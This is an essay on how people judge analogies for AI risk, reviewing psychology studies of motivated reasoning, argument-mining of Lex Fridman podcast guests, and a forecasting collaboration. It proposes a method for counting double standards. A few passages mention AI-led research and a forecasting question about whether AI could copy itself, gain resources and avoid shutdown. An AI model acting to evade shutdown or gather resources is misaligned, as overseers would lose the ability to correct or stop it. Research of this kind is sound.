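Most economic statistics are still consistent with AI following electricity's path. Thompson noted in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but other changes since the pandemic could also explain some of the gap.

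Narayanan and Kapoor once emphasized that ChatGPT took a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. More than a billion people now use AI, but by their own standard, the number of users is a poor measure of how far AI has changed people's work. It would be unfair to accept that standard and still count the billion users against them.

The figures from inside AI companies look much less like electrification. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress hadn't sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's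 recent gains.

The outside evaluator METR has calculated that text prediction by OpenAI's base models has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is what one would expect if Davidson's loop had started to work inside the laboratories, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to AI's own research.

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence for slow change, because both sides expected it. In *AI 2027*, output takes off only near the end of 2027, and Davidson's loop requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including running factories. The growth of AI-led research is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a gradual increase in automated research, but their 2025 claim that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement now looks too confident. The history of electricity is a poor guide on this point,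 because electric motors never designed better electric motors.

So far, electrification is the better comparison for the economy as a whole, and the feedback loop is becoming the better one for AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they argue that faster research won't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. Their forecast will face a much harder test if research keeps accelerating. They will have been right about where the obstacles are if AI's share of work hours and the growth of productivity still rise only slowly after several years of accelerating research. If both climb steeply within a few years, the forty-year electrification of factories will have been the wrong precedent.

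## Experiments on how prior beliefs affect the judging of analogies

The disputes over the evolution, nuclear weapons and electricity analogies depend partly on how much AI resembles something else, and people on opposite sides rarely agree about that. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether opinions distort such judgments. Their participants compared legal cases or rated political arguments, not analogies for AI, so the results apply to the AI debate only if people judge analogies for AI in much the same way.

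The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (Braman and Nelson, 2007), one with undergraduates and the other with undergraduates and law students. All participants read a mock newspaper article about a lawsuit over unlawful discrimination. The article also described an earlier case that served as a precedent, and participants judged whether this case (the source) was analogous to the new lawsuit (the target).

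In both experiments, people were more likely to find the precedent analogous when its outcome supported the result they favored in the new lawsuit. The abstract of *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* gives the direction of this effect but not its size or the sample sizes.

Braman and Nelson predicted that opinions would matter most when the two cases were moderately similar, and both experiments supported this. Suppose a restaurant turns away a customer because of her religion. The resemblance would be hard to deny if the precedent were about a hotel that did the same thing, and hard to see if it were about a late delivery of timber. But if the precedent is about a private club that refused to admit women, readers who want the customer to win can point out that both businesses excluded someone unfairly, and readers who don't can point out that a club isn't open to the public. Research on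 mock jurors has similarly found that people are more likely to bend new information toward a verdict they already prefer when the information is ambiguous, according to *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury procedures.

Most of the analogies in the AI debate fall in this middle range. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI, for example, could both endanger whole societies, but they differ in the ways that Hatz lists. Analogies at the extremes don't cause long arguments, since hardly anyone will defend the comparison between a language model and a mattress. There may be even more room for bias with AI than with lawsuits, because people disagree about what features advanced AI will have, while the facts of a past lawsuit are fixed.

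### Whether legal training helps

Braman and Nelson's law students saw the cases somewhat differently from the undergraduates, but their legal training didn't seem to reduce the bias. Law students aren't judges, though, and the handbook chapter *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) warns that ordinary people usually behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks.

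*'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) tested 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines over matters like climate change. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience help people resist political bias, but only when a decision calls for legal reasoning.

One possible reason is that lawyers share rules about what makes two cases alike. Braman argues in *Law, Politics, and Perception* that judges' preferences affect their decisions, but that their belief that they must follow accepted rules of legal analysis significantly limits this effect. Nobody has comparable rules for AI analogies. Knowing how neural networks learn may do little to protect a machine learning researcher from bias when judging whether the history of electricity is a good guide to AI.

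### Analogies and precedents on divisive issues

Opinions don't always have the effect that researchers expect. Saner and Schunn (2002), in *The Role of Prior Beliefs in Processing Analogical Arguments*, recruited people mainly from Usenet newsgroups, an early kind of online forum. Participants answered 14 questions about abortion and gun control, then read a short scenario on each issue that used an unfamiliar comparison to argue for one side. They rated how much they agreed with each scenario and wrote a reply. The researchers checked whether each reply addressed the analogy (by attacking it, building on it or offering a different one) or ignored it and just gave an opinion on the issue.

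Saner and Schunn expected people's existing opinions to predict whether they would address the analogy, but found no significant relationship on either issue. They did find that scenarios that won more agreement also drew more replies that addressed the analogy, which they took as evidence that opinions influence how people process analogies. That conclusion seems too strong, because a clearer analogy could lead to both more agreement and more attention. The study also can't show whether anyone judged an analogy unfairly, because it counted replies that refuted the analogy the same as replies that extended it.

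A recent study of precedent also has mixed results. In *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, Saks and Borgida (2026) asked Americans about two decisions in which the Supreme Court abandoned a precedent. In *Dobbs*, the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion. In *Loper Bright*, it ended a rule that let federal agencies fill in the details of unclear laws. The 270 participants in the final sample first said how much they valued precedent in general, and later said whether they would have upheld the precedent in each case.

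Liberals and conservatives valued precedent about equally in general. How much participants valued precedent had no detectable effect on whether they chose to uphold *Roe*, but the odds of upholding it were about 85% lower for pro-life participants than for pro-choice participants. In the more obscure *Loper Bright* case, participants who valued precedent more were somewhat more likely to uphold the precedent.

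People seem to follow the principle of precedent until it leads to a conclusion they don't want, a bit like Heraclitus, who applied his theory of identity only when he wanted someone else's cows. But the evidence for this is weak, because the effect in *Loper Bright* was only just significant, and a significant result in one case and a nonsignificant one in the other don't prove that the two cases differ.

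Conservatives and liberals differed most in how they rated the winning arguments. In *Dobbs*, 57% of conservatives called the winning argument very or extremely strong, compared with 12% of liberals. In *Loper Bright*, the figures were 39% and 27%. But the winning argument in *Dobbs* was that the Constitution contains no right to abortion, so a liberal who called it weak may just have been disagreeing with the conclusion. Saks and Borgida also looked for two other signs of bias, poor memory for the facts and extra time spent on unwelcome material, and found neither consistently. Pro-life participants spent longer reading about *Dobbs*, even though the decision favored their side.

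The study is less relevant to AI than Braman and Nelson's because Saks and Borgida asked whether to keep a precedent, not how similar two cases were.

### Ratings of political arguments

Researchers have studied arguments in general much more than analogies. Kunda (1990) distinguished the motive to reach an accurate conclusion, whatever it is, from the motive to reach a particular conclusion. Researchers usually use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning driven by the second motive.

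In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tried to encourage the first motive and still found what looked like the second. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from publications of political parties and groups like the National Rifle Association. Although the instructions told students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, on average they rated arguments for their own side higher.

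The table shows how much the balance of ratings differed between a student completely opposed to the policy and one completely in favor, as a fraction of the whole scale. Zero would mean that attitudes made no difference.

| Experiment and issue | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, affirmative action | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| First, gun control | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
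| Second, affirmative action | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Second, gun control | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The most knowledgeable students showed a clear bias every time. The least knowledgeable showed a statistically significant bias only once, on gun control in the first experiment. Each of these smaller groups had 17 to 24 students, so the individual figures are very rough.

Taber and Lodge think knowledgeable people are more biased because they know more that they can use against arguments they dislike. Students who knew a lot about politics or held strong opinions spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50%) longer on unwelcome arguments. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts. They wrote more thoughts about unwelcome arguments, and nearly all of these were critical. In another task, where students chose which arguments to read, knowledgeable opponents of gun control picked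 an average of six from their own side and two from the other.

This should worry people who argue about AI, since most of them care about the subject and know a lot about it. But it isn't clear that knowledge generally makes people more biased. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) tested 124 students on six issues, including animal testing and the death penalty. These students also preferred arguments for their own side, and the preference was stronger among those with more extreme opinions, but political knowledge made no detectable difference. In both studies, "knowledge" meant general political knowledge, such as how many votes in Congress it takes to override a veto. Neither study shows what happens when someone knows a lot about the exact question in dispute.

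Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress (2016), in *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias*, questioned how researchers like Taber and Lodge measure the bias. Most studies sort arguments into for and against, although some arguments are much more extreme than others. In four new studies, people rated six arguments about either online courses or learning with mobile devices, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favor. The researchers then fitted each person's ratings with a line that could bend in the middle, allowing different slopes for the opposing and supporting arguments.

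People's attitudes affected their ratings of all the supporting arguments, and the effect grew as the arguments became more extreme. Ratings of the opposing arguments showed no such regular pattern. Online courses are a much less heated subject than gun control, so this asymmetry may not appear for every subject. Still, people may not be equally biased about alarming and reassuring analogies for AI, or about mild and extreme ones.

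### Whether biased ratings make people more extreme

After rating a balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third of students in Taber and Lodge's study held attitudes that were on average 27% more extreme than before. This is discouraging for the hope that critics who rate an unwelcome analogy too harshly might still learn something from it.

Other researchers have often failed to find that people's views become more extreme. Taber and Lodge point out that even the famous capital punishment experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper is unconvincing on this point, because the experimenters asked people whether their views had become more extreme instead of measuring their views before and after. Several later studies that did measure them found no such change.

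Bardolph and Coulson didn't find it either. Their students read six arguments for one policy, six against another, and three on each side of a third. On average, students moved toward the side whose arguments they had read, and the balanced set left the average opinion unchanged, even though students preferred the arguments that agreed with them. So when a skeptic gives the evolution analogy a low mark, or a pessimist gives the electricity analogy a low mark, that doesn't prove the analogy had no effect on them.

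### Experiments that assign people a side

Someone who gives an unwelcome argument a low rating may want it to be wrong, or may have good reasons for thinking that it is. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order in which people receive information to try to tell these explanations apart.

The order shouldn't affect what a perfectly rational person ends up believing, but someone who knows which conclusion they want may interpret everything that follows in a way that favors it.

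In the first study, participants considered real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They saw examples of who endorsed each proposition and some reasons for or against it, with either the endorsements or the reasons first. Participants showed all the usual signs of bias. They rated a reason as more persuasive when it fit their earlier opinion or their party's endorsement, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in favor. But the order made no detectable difference, and participants didn't remember reasons any better when the reasons agreed with their party. They may simply have believed that their party usually supports good policies.

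The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Support for the proposition was higher among people who had to defend it than among people who had to oppose it, judging by how they said they would vote. The difference was about 7% among people who learned their side after reading the information and nearly 12% among people who learned it before.

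The gap of 7% could come from writing the argument, since people may persuade themselves or try to please the experimenter. The increase to 12% is harder to explain that way. Little and Nunnari also asked people for their opinions during the reading. Those who already knew they would argue in favor became more favorable as they read, which accounted for about half of the increase. This check was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. A planned test of whether people better remembered information that helped their side found only a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

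Earlier experiments that assigned people a side mostly agree. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty, and speculate that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

Many people who discuss AI risk in public argue for a side, some of them for a living. Unlike the participants, they chose their side, perhaps because of good evidence. A coin toss is no reason to think a ballot proposition is wise, so any effect of the assigned side is a mistake. But a pessimist who has studied AI for ten years may have good reasons to doubt a reassuring analogy. The experiment is more like a public debate about AI in which the speakers let the organizer choose their sides.

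Explaining a judgment can make it worse. Sieck and Schooler had people rate how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs were alike only on the surface. People who wrote down their reasons rated the analogies as sounder than a control group did, and they were worse at telling superficial similarity from real similarity. They had no side to defend, so wishful thinking can't explain the result.

### Wishes and earlier beliefs

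Most of the other experiments can't separate wishful thinking from reasonable reliance on earlier beliefs. As the earlier numerical example showed, someone who is already confident of a claim can rationally trust an analogy that supports it more than one that opposes it. Taber and Lodge accept that, on one view, their readers could replace the word "bias" with "skepticism" throughout the article. They also have some sympathy with the opposite view that a person who bends all new information to fit old beliefs can't respond rationally to the world.

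The participants' judgments in Braman and Nelson's research might be reasonable, though they may seem harder to excuse because a precedent's outcome doesn't change how similar its facts are to those of another case. Suppose you are sure that the customer should win her lawsuit, and you also trust the court that ruled against the plaintiff in the earlier case. You might reasonably infer that the two cases differ in some important way, even if you can't yet say how.

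As with analogies for AI, that would justify looking for the difference, but not denying a similarity someone has already pointed out. A study that collects only overall verdicts can't show whether people are looking for the difference or denying the similarity.

The order test is also imperfect, because people tend to remember what comes first and last, whatever they want to believe. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the endorsement or the assigned side first or last. Comparing their two studies also helps, since a general effect of order should have appeared in both.

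### Metaphors for AI

There doesn't seem to be any experiment in which people judged analogies for AI. The nearest thing is a survey, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from a nationally representative sample of Americans, who described AI in their own metaphors. The researchers identified 20 common metaphors and measured how warm, competent and humanlike each response made AI seem. Together, the metaphors and these measures accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it.

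The survey shows that people's metaphors are related to their attitudes, but not which comes first. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, or someone who already distrusts it might choose that word. Nobody had to evaluate a metaphor that supported a conclusion they disliked, so the survey can't reveal a double standard.

Researchers could test AI analogies directly by combining Braman and Nelson's method with Little and Nunnari's. They could first ask people how dangerous they think AI is, then describe a past technology under an invented name so nobody recognized it. Half the participants would learn whether it ended in disaster before reading the description, and half after. Everyone would then rate how closely each feature matched AI. If pessimists and skeptics disagreed more when they knew the ending first, their earlier beliefs alone couldn't easily explain the difference,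 because both halves would have the same information when they gave their ratings.

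## How often each side applies a double standard

Published charges of double standards can't show which side applies them more often. Each charge rests on one or a few examples, usually chosen by an opponent. Barnett set out to criticize the analogies of people who worry about AI, so his main example was one of those people. Someone with the opposite complaint might have chosen LeCun. To compare the two sides, researchers would have to collect cases before knowing how they would turn out, then count the double standards on each side.

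The laboratory evidence suggests that people on both sides probably judge analogies unfairly at times, but it doesn't show which side does it more. The closest evidence on that question comes from some larger studies that compare how the two sides argue about AI, though none of them counts double standards.

### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

AI researchers, executives and critics talk for two or three hours at a time on the Lex Fridman podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the guests' arguments from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

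Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what a guest had said about AI's risks and effects. A third model, GPT-4.1, checked the two summaries against the transcript and wrote a final one. The first two models then broke this summary into conclusions and their supporting premises, and GPT-4.1 again wrote the final version. Every premise got one of five labels: a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. The models also added premises that the guest had left unstated.

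This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85, against 5.47). But after controlling for topic, Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides used much the same mix of premise types. On both sides, each type's share was within two percentage points of its share in neutral conclusions.

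This is evidence against the idea that one side argues from facts and the other from values or speculation. But we can learn almost nothing from it about double standards, because two essays can contain the same proportion of statistics even if one author checks only the statistics that go against their view.

To find where guests disagreed, Koçak and colleagues also paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one. The models found a real conflict in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, and about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over causes or forecasts. This method can't find double standards because it compares each guest only with other guests. Koçak and colleagues left out 40 pairs in which one person had supplied both conclusions. A fairly small change would let the models compare each guest's own judgments with one another.

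### How people checked the models' work

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, which used output from November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and the students noticed that the models had missed some arguments. With output from June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

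That is a good result, but the students worked from the summaries, not the conversations, so they had no way to notice if the models had dropped an analogy while summarizing. This could easily happen, because one purpose of the summaries was to remove digressions, and a passing comparison to jet engines can look like one.

The students also didn't check the models' comparisons between guests, which are closer to what would be needed to count double standards. For existential risk, the first two models found the same conflict 74% of the time and traced it to exactly the same premises 60% of the time.

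### Analogies in the podcast data

None of the five labels is for analogies, so the models gave them other labels. They labeled LeCun's jet engine analogy a fact. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever, compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. The models split this into a fact (such machines are impossible) and a definition (controlling AI is analogous to building one).

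The models classified the conflict between LeCun's jet engine analogy and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine analogy as a disagreement about causes. They also classified it as depending on a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on that forecast, they would presumably have little reason to argue over the analogies.

In another comparison, between the roboticist Ayanna Howard and the writer Rob Reid, a model invented a label for a clash of analogies. Koçak and colleagues changed the label to "causal" and described the dispute as "dueling causal analogies".

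The appendix groups similar arguments together and gives the number of speakers who made them. Some of the groups accept or reject an analogy:

- One optimistic guest called the comparison with nuclear weapons invalid and said it encouraged fatalism.
- Four pessimistic guests expected machines to turn on their makers, as in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. Two optimistic guests blamed this fear on a century of fiction about robots.
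- Eight optimistic guests expected AI to create new jobs as earlier technologies had. Two pessimistic guests thought AI was too different for the pattern to hold.

Optimists seem to reject humans as a guide to AI when the comparison is alarming and accept them when it is reassuring. Five optimistic speakers argued that AI won't want to dominate anyone because evolution gave people that desire and AI didn't evolve. Two speakers argued that advanced AIs will keep one another in check because, like humans, they will have many different goals. The pessimists' arguments have a similar problem. Four speakers said that a superintelligence's mind may be too alien for people to predict, and one predicted that AIs will displace people because evolutionary selection will favor the more capable or aggressive ones.

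But the appendix doesn't show whether the same person made both arguments in either case, so neither contrast establishes a double standard.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

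Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended them. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

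| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

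The groups' estimates barely changed, and many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their own. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Stubbornness could explain it, but so could familiarity, since someone who already knew the arguments had no reason to change an estimate on hearing them again. It also isn't unusual for opponents to finish an adversarial collaboration without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave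 answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### Whether precedent and the burden of proof explain the gap

In another case of reference class tennis, the two groups started from different precedents. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. For example, large mammals disappeared from most continents after humans came.

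They also disagreed about what counts as proof. The concerned participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If it didn't, the median concerned participant's would fall from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

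Disputes over precedent and proof are probably part of the explanation, but nobody measured how large a part. Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These may not be separate causes, since a person who thinks the world changes slowly will expect AI to take longer to surpass us.

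The podcast data contain similar disputes. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments about existential risk under five questions, one of which is whether precaution is premature or overdue. On the podcast, Marc Andreessen demanded "extraordinary proof" of extinction claims and called them untestable. Yudkowsky described a specific way an AI might escape. In the models' analysis, their disagreement stemmed partly from different views on whether such claims can be tested.

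None of this shows that either side was unfair. A skeptic who dismissed the analogy to extinct mammals because AI isn't a species would be applying a double standard only if they ignored an equally serious flaw in the analogy to the history of slow change. That analogy may have such a flaw, since nothing in that history was smarter than people. A concerned participant who dismissed the history of slow change because AI is unprecedented could also be applying a double standard, since the same objection applies to the mammals. Researchers would have to examine what each participant wrote to find out whether anyone applied a double standard.

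The project also can't distinguish differences between camps from differences between professions, because most of the skeptics were general forecasters and all of the concerned participants were experts. The forecasts date from spring 2023, only weeks after GPT-4's release, so they may be a poor guide to what the same people think now.

### What a proper count would involve

A study of double standards should count pairs of judgments in which one person rejects an analogy for AI because of some difference and accepts another analogy. The people classifying the cases could then use the five conditions as a checklist.

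| Condition | What the coder records | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same person judges both analogies | Author and date of each judgment | The pair doesn't count |
| Both analogies have the same role | Whether each one illustrates, shows a possibility or makes a forecast | The pair doesn't count |
| The accepted analogy has the same flaw or one at least as serious | A rating of how much each flaw weakens the conclusion | No double standard |
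| The author doesn't address that flaw | Any passage that does, including in the author's other work from that year | No double standard |
| No good reason for a stricter test is available | Any such reason, whether or not the author gives it | No double standard |

The first two rows determine how many cases there are, and the other three determine how many of them are double standards. Coders also need a "can't tell" option, or they will have to guess.

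Yampolskiy's argument on the podcast shows how hard the third row can be. According to the models' version, he says that cybersecurity offers no reassurance about AI because people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but not from an existential catastrophe. He also compares keeping AI safe forever to keeping the most complex software ever written bug-free for a century or more. People can usually recover from ordinary software bugs too, so his objection to the cybersecurity comparison also applies to his own.

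The objection that a single AI failure could be fatal weakens the cybersecurity analogy much more than the software bug analogy. Cybersecurity is reassuring largely because defenders get another chance. Software would probably still have bugs if one bug could be fatal, though programmers would surely try harder. A coder classifying this case should therefore probably answer that the third condition fails. A skeptical coder might disagree, so every case needs at least two coders.

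### Choosing the analogies and the authors

If the researchers searched only for analogies that people already complain about, they would repeat the accusers' selection of cases. They could start instead from the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey of 55 analogies. It includes animals, aliens, brains, evolution, nuclear weapons, electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine. The researchers would have to remove entries like "software" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", which describe AI more than they compare it to anything. Maas says the survey isn't exhaustive, and his summary table has no entry for jet engines, so the researchers could add sources from other collections, such as the nuclear cases in Hatz's review.

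They should then draw equal numbers of pessimists and skeptics, and within each camp equal numbers of prominent and ordinary writers. Prominent people give long interviews, which their opponents search for mistakes. Ordinary writers are harder to find, but a large collection of text could supply them. For example, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, and 57 interviews with people who work in the field. It identified broad disputes, such as whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind. However, the popularity of a comparison in such a collection doesn't show how fairly anyone judges it.

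The two camps also publish in different places. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the existential risk debate mostly make their case in the media, blogs and social media posts, and seldom in academic papers. Pessimists publish in both popular and academic venues. A study that compared pessimists' papers with skeptics' posts would mostly measure the difference between papers and posts. A short post has no room to address a flaw in an analogy, which is why coders using the checklist also look at the author's other work. The researchers should also compare the two camps within the same format, such as interviews with interviews and posts with posts.

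### How many cases the study needs

Suppose that one camp applies a double standard in 50% of its cases and the other in 35%. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed from each camp is:

cases per camp = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 50% and 35%, the answer is about 167. The number rises steeply as the rates get closer:

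| True rates in the two camps | Cases needed per camp |
|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 167 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |

The podcast contained too few cases. It had only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and many of those involve no analogy.

The formula assumes the cases are independent, but two cases from the same author tend to turn out alike. If each author supplied three cases with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study would need 1.6 times as many cases, or about 267 per camp instead of 167.

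Coders' mistakes also raise the number of cases the study needs. If coders misjudge a fifth of the double standards and a fifth of the fair cases, true rates of 50% and 35% will appear as 50% and 41%, and the study will need about 477 cases per camp.

Researchers should report how often the coders agree after correcting for chance. Two coders who each marked a random 10% of cases as double standards would agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would mark the same cases as fair. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two coders who each marked 10% of cases agreed on 91% of them, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.5.

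### Likely distortions

The coders' own views about AI can bias the results. Suppose skeptics and pessimists each apply a double standard in 20% of cases, and the coders, who are mostly pessimists, identify all of these. If the coders also wrongly find a double standard in 20% of the skeptics' fair cases but only 5% of the pessimists', the measured rates will be 36% for skeptics and 24% for pessimists. Collecting more cases won't remove this bias.

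Hiding the authors' names would help only a little, because somebody who accepts the chimpanzee analogy and rejects the Google Maps analogy is fairly obviously not a skeptic. For the third condition, researchers can also hide which analogy the author accepted, and ask one group of coders how much a given difference weakens a given analogy. The last two conditions require reading what the author wrote, so each case should have one pessimistic coder and one skeptical coder, and the study should report their results separately. The coders should also guess each author's camp, because if most of their guesses are right, hiding the names has failed.

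It would also help if the two sides designed the study together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with a total of 6,181 participants, that tested rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to reluctance to change one's mind in response to evidence. The researchers registered their plans in advance. Pessimists and skeptics could likewise agree on the checklist, and on what result would count against each side, before anyone reads the cases.

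Where people write can also affect how often they apply a double standard. On a forum where most readers are pessimists, a skeptic who judges two analogies unevenly will soon be criticized and may learn to be careful, while a pessimist who does the same may only be praised. Skeptics would then look fairer there than they are elsewhere, and the reverse could happen on a site full of skeptics. The study should therefore sample what each camp writes for both friendly and hostile audiences.

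Finally, one camp may use more analogies. Suppose the researchers find 200 usable pairs from pessimists, 40 of them double standards, and 50 from skeptics, 15 of them double standards. Pessimists have applied more than twice as many double standards, but their rate is 20% and the skeptics' is 30%. A reader will come across more examples from pessimists and could easily conclude that they are the less fair side. The rate can mislead too, because a writer who never mentions the other side's analogies produces no pairs to check. The study should therefore also report how many authors in each camp never discussed an opposing analogy.

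## How to argue from analogy by one standard

Comparing the two camps would take hundreds of cases, but a writer can check one argument in an afternoon. The five conditions are for judging an accusation against someone else. The following steps are for anyone about to publish an analogy for AI, or reviewing a draft that contains one:

1. State the one claim that the analogy supports, and its role.
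2. List the differences from AI that would defeat the analogy, before looking at any rival.
3. Apply the list to your own analogy and to the rival.
4. Present the best rival analogy alongside your own.
5. Ask whether you would judge the source the same way if it pointed to the opposite conclusion.

An analogy that only illustrates an idea needs just the first step.

### What each step costs and how it goes wrong

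Nobody can tell which differences would defeat the analogy "AI is like a pathogen" until someone says how the two are supposed to be alike. David Manheim's post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between the two dangers are more compelling than the similarities. A commenter named Steve responded by asking whether the similarities between Steve and David were more compelling than the differences. The two men are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy but probably not in one about movies, so the question can't be answered until someone says what the comparison is for. Manheim replied that people really do make sloppy comparisons between AI and biology. But he accepted some specific ones, such as that countries will pursue AI as they pursued biological weapons, because it looks powerful and they don't appreciate the danger if it escapes their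 control.

Stating the claim takes a few minutes. It also tends to make the analogy less exciting, because much of its force came from people's other associations with plagues. Writers often state a claim so modest that no one disputes it, such as "AI could be dangerous", and then argue as if the analogy had established a much stronger one.

Listing the differences takes longer because the writer has to find out why the source case turned out as it did, which can mean a day of reading about a subject they know mostly from anecdotes. The list should come before any comparison, because someone already comparing two analogies will be tempted to include only the flaws of the one they dislike. Most people in this debate already know which analogies the other side favors, so it helps to ask an opponent to write the list. An entry such as "AI is unprecedented" is too broad, because it would rule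 out every analogy, including the writer's own.

When writers apply the list, they usually find that their own analogy fails somewhere, and they have to admit this in print. They can easily mark their own side too generously by deciding that a flaw "largely" applies to the rival's source but only "partly" to theirs, when the facts are much the same. Writing a sentence of evidence beside each mark makes this harder and gives a reviewer something to check.

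Chris Leong proposed pairing analogies in his reply to Barnett. A writer would describe one analogy and a plausible alternative, then explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. He thought this suited longer texts because it takes up space. Readers may also remember the alternative and forget the argument against it. A writer can cheat by picking a weak alternative like the toaster, so it is better to use one that an opponent has put forward.

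Time's interview with LeCun contains a good pair of opposing analogies. The interviewer mentioned a Stanford researcher who had compared Meta's free release of its AI to making "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". LeCun answered with the printing press, which helped people with bad intentions spread disinformation but did far more good than harm. Seeing both comparisons makes it clear that the dispute is about whether people will use a free model mostly to spread information or whether it will make violence much easier.

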